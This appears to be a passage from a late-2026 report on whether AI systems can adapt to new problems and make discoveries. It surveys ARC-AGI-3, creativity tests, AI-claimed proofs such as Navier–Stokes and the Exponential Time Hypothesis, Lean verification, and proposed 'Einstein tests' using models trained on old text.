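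Sceptics suspect that developers have trained their models on so many similar puzzles that the format is no longer new. This is easy to do with the grid puzzles, because a model can invent new ones, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 received grids of bare numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

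For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence of such training is indirect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It also reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move when a Witness game used common mechanics, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzle games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. These results may not hold for Astra.

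The history of the benchmarks gives the sceptics some support. ARC Prize twice released a new version that people could solve but on which the best models of the day scored close to zero. Models with a general ability to adapt should have done better at first. However, part of the second drop was probably due to the harness, and the models recovered from it faster. They took about 18 months to master ARC-AGI-2 and less than six to master ARC-AGI-3.

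A system can benefit from practice and still adapt to new problems. A person who has played hundreds of puzzle games is better at the next one, but still has to work out its rules. Astra also had to work out the rules of the private games, so it did solve new problems, but developers could have prepared it for games of that kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection to Chollet's whole approach, arguing that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes a stricter check on ARC-AGI-1 that tests whether a solver can reuse an inferred rule in closely related tasks. The most informative test would use a format that no developer had seen, so each format could serve only once.

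### The cost of adapting

Machines may also adapt at a much higher cost than people. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished. On those figures, Astra was around twenty times as expensive. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. That would make Astra about half a million times as expensive, though this compares the price a company charges with the cost of energy alone.

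Cost is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do, because it varies so much. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Astra's most accurate run cost less than any of its runs on the Standard harness.

The number of examples matters more under Chollet's definition. Astra needs less experience within a game than people do, but Chollet's formula also counts its earlier training on trillions of tokens and perhaps a great many practice puzzles. People start with an advantage too, from evolution and years of childhood, but no child learns from nearly that much text. Developers do not publish their training data in enough detail for anyone to calculate the efficiency Chollet describes. Astra has passed the typical adult at learning a new ARC game, but its overall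 efficiency as a learner is therefore unknown.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite goal that the designer knew in advance, so even a perfect score reaches only step 2 of the five-step scale. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where no designer knows the answer.

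## Have machines made discoveries of their own?

By the end of 2026, machines had answered many questions that nobody had answered before, nearly all of them in mathematics and computer science. How much such an answer shows about the machine depends on who posed the question, who checked the answer, and how much of the method was new.

### Word-association tests

Creativity tests are the weakest evidence because they don't require a discovery. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or a model lists ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. A program represents each word by numbers derived from the words that usually appear near it, and the score is the average distance between the words. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared a range of models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 and several later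 models scored above the human average, but no model on their list, which runs to June 2025, matched the average of the top half of the people.

The second result is less of a defeat for the models than it sounds, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked the top half by their scores on this same test. If scores follow a bell curve, that group's average is at about the 79th percentile. At its most random setting, GPT-4's average was higher than 72 per cent of the human scores, so it beat about two-fifths of the people in the top half.

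GPT-4's lists also resembled one another. The word "microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of them, and "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of those from a later version, GPT-4-turbo. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4 per cent. A single list from GPT-4 is more varied than the average person's, but a thousand people would probably produce many more distinct words than a thousand runs of GPT-4 at its usual setting.

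*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) questions whether the task measures creativity in language models, since in people it mainly measures novelty. The paper compares the models with two uncreative programs. One draws random words from a dictionary, and the other has built-in knowledge of how to get a high score. Random words tend to be unrelated, so a program can easily produce novelty without value, as Turing's number program did. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gave the task to 35 models with up to 2.4 trillion parameters and found that greater size helped less and less. These studies provide little evidence about research ability, because even a perfect list of words doesn't answer an open question.

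### Erdős's problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies often test their models on them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. In January 2026 OpenAI and another company, Harmonic, said that their systems had solved an Erdős problem, but some mathematicians thought the solution resembled earlier human work (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026).

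Later results are harder to dismiss. In May 2026 OpenAI published a model's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten more long-standing problems. OpenAI said that nobody had made progress on the main question in each for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing.

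The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would show that the model is very strong at mathematics, but if OpenAI tried 2,000 problems, the model solved only 0.5% of them, at a total cost of up to $4 million. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős reveals the success rate, which is still modest, because it gives models a fixed budget for a fixed list of 68 open problems, of which they have solved 2.

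### What a Lean check guarantees

Most of the stronger claims depend on Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write proofs. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) explains that any proof breaks down into tiny steps, each routine enough for a computer to check. Lean's central program, the kernel, checks every step against the definitions and assumptions in the code. Readers therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is useful because language models can write convincing arguments that are wrong.

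Lean checks only what is in the code. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, because a mistake in a definition can result in a valid proof of a different statement. The check also doesn't establish whether the result was already in the literature or whether it is important.

The check also doesn't cover a written proof that comes with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0. When a user told GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code because it proved the theorem, even though the written argument was still wrong.

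Bastounis and colleagues also show that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can always do. The result is about translating all possible texts, so, like the proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn, it leaves open whether the cases people care about are much easier.

### The 722 manuscripts

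On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to published results.

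Most results came from one fixed procedure, which used on average as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions include the work on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up people edited for readability.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to the news site Infobae. The newspaper Mint reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are a small share of the 722, but hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Reports differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

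Mathematicians disagreed about the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than he had seen before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked a new era. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the solution to one of his favourite problems.

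An unreadable proof may still be correct, so these complaints are stronger objections to the manuscripts as explanations than as discoveries. To check a formalised result, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the original problem, which is usually manageable. Experts have to read the proofs of the other results. The mathematicians Infobae cites expect that understanding everything could take months or years, so most of the unformalised results are still only claims in December 2026.

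### Navier–Stokes

The same model had already produced a more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the answer is no. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until its speed becomes infinite. The result applies to the equations and not to real fluids, which can't do this because they consist of molecules.

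OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what the company's staff and its agents each did. On 1 September the staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, so they set agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

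On this account, people chose the problem and managed the search, and the agents did the mathematics. That division is less clear in the paper itself. The European Mathematical Society points out in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They build an infinite series of smooth flows that together produce an infinite speed. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular force. The prize problem requires a smooth one, and OpenAI's agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the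 heroes of the story.

Mihăilescu also used known methods to prove Catalan's conjecture, but he had to see that they would apply to it. In the agents' case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already applied their method to this family of equations and shown how much it could do. The agents solved the part on which the experts were stuck, which was more than routine work, but they did not devise the whole approach.

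Some of the remaining doubt is about where the agents' ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using several companies' models on the Euler equations with a smooth force. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they published their own solution, with Lean proofs. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard of their progress and then adopted their method for the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company, including on Navier–Stokes, where the two methods are similar. He said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means.

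OpenAI concedes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler equations and that their rumoured success prompted its own effort. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't test this, so they have only OpenAI's word that the discovery was independent.

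Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the proof with its Lean code and found that they do not match. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result requires, while the closest theorem in the code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code proves the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

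As of December 2026, there is therefore good reason to believe the theorem, but less reason to trust the paper meant to explain it. Mathematicians were still working through the paper's argument two months after the announcement. If the paper contains a mistake, the theorem still holds, but readers could learn a false lemma and use it elsewhere.

### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

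On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and handled each differently. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company will not seek academic credit for them and that outside experts will write the explanations of the last two.

| Claim | Published material | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Kakeya conjecture is true in every dimension | The model's written proof | A specialist has written an exposition that treats it as proved |
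| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Written proof and Lean code | Leading specialists treat it as refuted, and Anthropic has a second refutation |
| Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | Lean code only | A committee of five physicists is satisfied |

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. The conjecture began with a question about how little space a pencil can sweep through while turning to point in every direction, as described in Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025). An infinitely thin pencil can do this in a plane without covering any area. The conjecture limits how quickly the space can shrink as a thick pencil gets thinner.

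The model reached that result by proving a stronger statement, Christopher Sogge's local smoothing conjecture about waves. A wave can concentrate at a point at one moment, and the conjecture gives the best possible limit on how concentrated it can be on average over a period of time. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (Xiangyu Wang, 2026) explains the proof for specialists. Earlier researchers had mostly split the wave into pieces that travel in different directions, then worked from one scale to the next through a chain of inequalities. Each inequality can lose information about how the pieces cancel. OpenAI's proof keeps the cancellation in the calculation by adding extra variables and constructing a conserved quantity from the whole wave.

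Xiangyu Wang, who made this judgement, had earlier extended the best partial results in even dimensions and knows how the older methods fell short. The mechanism has a precedent in work by the mathematician Denis Serre, and other parts of the construction are older still, but nobody had combined them in this way to attack the problem. Of the famous results, this is the best evidence that a machine can find a new method as well as a new answer.

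The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns puzzles with n yes-or-no switches and a list of conditions, each involving at most three switches. A computer can try every setting in about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that every method needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε greater than zero. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an algorithm that needs roughly this many steps, where c is a constant:

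2^(c × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below any fixed ε, which refutes the hypothesis. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With c left out and logarithms to base 2, the factor is about 0.97 for a million switches and still about 0.49 for 10^80 switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's approach can't beat existing methods on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, which is more than any computer will ever hold.

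The theoretical effects are also milder than the first headlines suggested. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems have no fast solution. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of these results survive almost unchanged under a weaker conjecture from 1990. For example, the old hypothesis ruled out finding a round trip through every point of a planar network in much less than 2^√n steps, and the weaker one still rules out doing so in 2^(n^0.49). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) does not treat the refutation as settled, saying only that the two companies "claim to refute" the hypothesis.

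A smaller refutation followed, this time using released models. The Hyperclique Hypothesis proposed a limit on how fast a computer can find a fully connected group in a network whose links each join three or more points. Nick Fischer found an algorithm that beats this limit in a long chat with GPT-6 Astra and refined it with Claude Opus 5.5, both with minimal human input (*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Fischer calls the result "almost entirely due to AI" but takes full responsibility for its correctness.

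Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Institute's problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, which means it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model addressed only the existence part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem. The committee had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, and its members do not claim to understand it fully.

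OpenAI invited the committee, although its own advisory panel of mathematicians had warned against this practice. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons, including biased selection and the risk that a company gains credibility from the reputations of the people it chooses. The published code reduces this risk because other physicists can repeat the comparison, but they can't learn much physics from it until the written proof is available.

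This proof probably uses a less original method than the Kakeya proof, because it builds on a programme that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban pursued in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, thinks that programme is very complex but faces no fundamental obstacle, and believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He considers the proof a very important milestone, but guesses that a solution to the mass gap is far off because nobody has left a comparable body of work to build on. If he is right, the mass gap would be a good test of whether machines can find their own approach to a problem.

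### Fields without automatic checking

The evidence is much thinner outside mathematics and computer science. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both statements can be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. But how much credit Claude deserves depends on what it added to four years of other people's work, which only a full record of the exchanges could show. A Lean proof is good evidence for a theorem no matter who had the idea, while a claim about an enzyme also needs laboratory work, which a language model can't do by itself. The case shows that a model can take part in a discovery in biology, but not that it can make one alone.

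Kirgis and colleagues ran a more direct test in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The questions came from people, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors judged the research and rejected it in both cases. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result.

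Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their own question. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, these agents failed to decide well which experiments would answer an open-ended question and whether the results justified the conclusion. No program can mark those decisions right or wrong. Mathematics mostly doesn't require them, because the problem statement fixes what counts as an answer.

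### Do machines choose their own problems?

Machines have reached step 3 of the five-step scale, solving open problems, and in mathematics they have solved problems much harder than the easiest ones at that step. Some of Erdős's problems may have stayed open because few people tried them, but leading mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes and the Kakeya conjecture for decades without success.

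Step 4 is posing a new problem worth solving, and people did this for all the famous results. They also chose which problems to attack. OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes because of a rumour, then focused on it because the Euler result made it look promising. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison quotes, fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions if a rumour can prompt a massive AI effort to solve their problem. AI companies would then lose a way to find good problems, at least until their models can find them alone.

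The agents must have posed many smaller questions during their 88 hours, such as which lemma to try next. This is part of research, but the target theorem helped them tell which questions were useful. Someone who opens up a new subject has no such target. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, computer scientists had to decide what to assume in its place. The proposals that Brunner and colleagues discuss are credited to people, who may well have used models to work them out.

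Since that refutation, researchers in the field have kept asking the same questions in the same terms, with slightly weaker answers. It therefore falls short of step 5, replacing a framework, even though many papers had relied on the hypothesis. No machine is known to have changed the assumptions of a science as Einstein did with relativity.

The strongest hint of step 4 comes from the 722 manuscripts. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's enquiry, and it has not published the prompts, which would show where the questions came from.

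## Could a machine have invented relativity from what was known before Einstein?

Albert Einstein's theories of relativity are the usual example of step 5, replacing a framework, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution. In special relativity (1905), the passage of time depends on how an observer is moving. General relativity (1915) explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. In the Einstein test, testers give a machine only the knowledge from before such a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. This is the most explicit proposal for settling whether machines can innovate at that level. Testers don't have to wait decades to judge the result, because they already know the answer.

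### The protocol

David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld published a detailed version of the test in May 2026. It has these steps:

1. The makers of the AI system hand over its design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the makers.
3. The committee collects the knowledge available before the breakthrough and removes everything later. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it may not use any other source.
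4. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.
5. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that people could have done at the time, they supply the results. If the experiment was impossible then, the system may design another, which the experts have to carry out.
6. The test ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

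The makers have to submit their design before the committee chooses a discovery, so they can't tailor the system to it. Keeping the guidance neutral is harder. Benrimoh and his co-authors warn against a "guiding hand", but their own example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. The theory predicted this effect, and experimenters did not confirm it until 1938. A physicist asked to explain it in 1904 would have learned much of the answer from the question.

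The formal comparison has a similar problem. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and failed. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz saved the ether by proposing that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect. By 1904 Lorentz had the equations that special relativity uses, including this one for time:

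t′ = (t − vx/c²) ÷ √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for an observer moving at speed v, and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock advances 8 hours while stationary clocks advance 10. Physicists before Einstein treated t′ as a convenient fiction, but Einstein said it was simply time. A machine that derived the equation but kept the ether would therefore not have made Einstein's discovery. Judges would have to assess how the machine interpreted the equation, which is less objective than checking the algebra.

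Benrimoh and his co-authors leave several decisions to future organisers, including the time limit and how many discoveries a system must make to pass. One success might be luck, but testing a system on a discovery from a different date requires another collection of texts and probably another expensive training run.

### Which year should the knowledge stop?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a simpler version. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invent the game of Go instead of just playing it well. He gave no cutoff date in those remarks. In February 2026, he set the cutoff at 1911 and asked for general relativity, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He said a system that succeeded would be AGI.

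The choice of year changes what the machine has to invent.

| Knowledge stops | Already published | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | Michelson and Morley's result; Lorentz's shortening of moving objects | Lorentz's equations of 1904, and Einstein's interpretation of them |
| Before Einstein's 1905 paper | Lorentz's equations of 1904 | Einstein's interpretation, and the two principles from which he derived the equations |
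| 1911 | Special relativity; the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects | Curved spacetime, and the equations that govern it |

Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it seems, because the machine could read Einstein's crucial idea about gravity. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, dates that idea to 1907, when Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. Einstein published it that year. The machine would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until November 1915. Testing whether it could also find the idea itself would require a cutoff of 1907 or earlier.

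### Models trained on old text

Frontier models are unsuitable for this test because their training data includes many accounts of relativity. Asking them to forget it doesn't help, since nobody can verify that it worked. A few researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one version of the model, reports that this text came to 22 billion tokens. Hla then trained the model further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that pre-1900 physics could not explain. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the radiation from hot objects. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

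It is hard to tell how much of that score reflects discovery. Physicists in 1900 knew thousands of facts, and we know only in hindsight that these few would overturn the old theory. The training directed the model to these observations and rewarded it for concluding that its physics failed to explain them. That is much more help than the neutral guidance in the protocol.

A second model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English-language books and newspapers, with a cutoff just before Einstein's paper. Einstein read mostly German, and much of the physics he relied on had appeared in German or French journals. A model could therefore fail simply because its training text lacked the papers he had read.

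Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Relativity was well known by then, so talkie can't rediscover it, but researchers can test it on later ideas. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

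So far they have tested whether Talkie can learn to program, although its training text predates digital computers. They showed it a few examples in the programming language Python and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. In one success, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. This is step 2 on the five-step scale, but it is good evidence of generalisation because the model can hardly have memorised any Python.

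Failures by such models are hard to interpret because the models are weak. There is less old text than the trillions of tokens a frontier model learns from, and its quality is poor because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. Hardly anyone would expect a model of that ability to invent relativity, so its failure would reveal little about the models of late 2026.

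To separate the effects of old text from those of small size, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the web. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, though the gap roughly halved once they removed questions that made no sense in 1930. A twin would also be useful in an Einstein test. If the twin could not follow the reasoning behind relativity even after reading about the theory, we could learn nothing about innovation from the older model's failure.

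Successes are hard to interpret because later knowledge leaks into the training data. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, despite a filter meant to remove such material. If one token in ten thousand came from later documents, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books. This would hardly matter for most purposes, but one footnote about moving clocks running slow could spoil a test on relativity.

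Training a model to hold conversations can also leak modern material into it. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier version of Talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of websites. They hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

Benrimoh and his co-authors also describe a forward-looking version of the test, in which the machine receives all present knowledge and has to make a new breakthrough. The answer can't leak because nobody has it yet. Recent results in mathematics have come closest to passing so far, but none of them replaced a framework.

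### Old discoveries in disguise

Instead of training a new model, researchers can hide which discovery they are asking about. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms. An appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment comparing named and disguised versions of the same episodes.

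For each episode, researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. In one episode, distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected, either because an unknown energy was speeding up the expansion of the universe or because grey dust was blocking their light. In another, a metal produced a pattern that no single ordinary crystal could, either because it was a new kind of ordered solid, now called a quasicrystal, or because it was several ordinary crystals grown together. The researchers also invented two episodes. They ran each episode 12 times in each of three forms, and guessing would have given 50 per cent.

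| Episode | Named | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystal or joined crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Statistics showing how well each explanation fitted the data did not help the model. It still chose correctly on relativity when the problem was disguised, but only because it could recognise the expression 1/√(1 − v²) whatever letters were used. Excluding relativity, it chose correctly in 17 of the 48 disguised trials with statistics, or 35 per cent.

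*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the episodes rather than judging them. Recall plausibly explains the results for the historical episodes, but it fits the invented ones less well. The model presumably had no history to recall for those, yet names raised its accuracy on them from 25 to 83 per cent. Meaningful names may also help a reader understand what each quantity does, and a physicist would surely find the disguised versions harder too. Five episodes and one small model are too few to draw conclusions about frontier models. The experiment is most useful as a warning that a model's ability to explain why Einstein was right is not evidence that it could have sided with him in 1905.

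### Laws in altered worlds

Another way to stop a model from relying on memory is to change the law of nature it has to find. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built 118 problems from published research in six disciplines and gave them to 14 models. In the real-world version, a model receives existing data and tries to find a formula that fits new data better than the published ones do. In the altered version, a simulator follows a hidden law made by changing the structure of a published formula. For example, the hidden law for earthquake shaking might include an extra term for the energy that rock absorbs over distance. The model starts without data and must find the law using a limited number of experiments.

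Huang and colleagues first tested each model's memory by giving it only the names of the variables and asking for the published formula. All 14 models could produce the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. Memory helped the models find the familiar part of a hidden law, which they did on average in 92 per cent of the problems with well-known formulas and 61 per cent of those with formulas that no model could recall. But they found the complete hidden law in only 12 to 13 per cent of problems, however well known the published formula was. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how much light a substance absorbs, every model found the familiar part but none found the rest.

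Results varied widely between models. GPT-6, the best model, found the complete law in 42 per cent of all problems, and in 39 per cent of those whose published formula no model could recall. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model, never found one. So GPT-6 can discover some laws that it can't have memorised, and a familiar starting point barely helps it. These results are stronger evidence about current models than the disguised episodes are.

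On the real-world problems, a formula can fit the data well and still make no scientific sense. One model's best formula for a nuclear physics problem, for example, included a resonance that does not exist. Models also often considered a better formula than the one they submitted. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose among five of its own answers, 60 per cent of the time it picked one that was worse than another on fit or scientific validity and better on neither.

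Even a perfect score would fall well short of inventing relativity. Huang and colleagues tell the models which variables to use, and the hidden law only extends a published one, whereas Einstein had to change what one of the variables meant.

### Can a language model form new axioms?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models can't take that step. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Suppose heavy rain always floods a certain cellar. Someone who knows this and hears heavy rain can conclude that the cellar will flood, which is deduction. Someone who has seen many floods after heavy rain can infer the general rule, which is induction. Someone who finds the cellar flooded and guesses that it rained is using abduction. Abduction proposes an explanation, which can include a rule nobody had thought of.

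Zahavy's argument about general relativity has four steps:

1. Einstein's principles were axioms, so he could not have deduced them.
2. Almost no data disagreed with Newton's theory, so he could not have reached them by induction.
3. He must therefore have used abduction, which he did by imagining physical sensations, such as those of an observer in an accelerating lift.
4. Language models have no such sensations to draw on, so they can't make the same leap.

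Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly deduce general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. It might even avoid an error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak.

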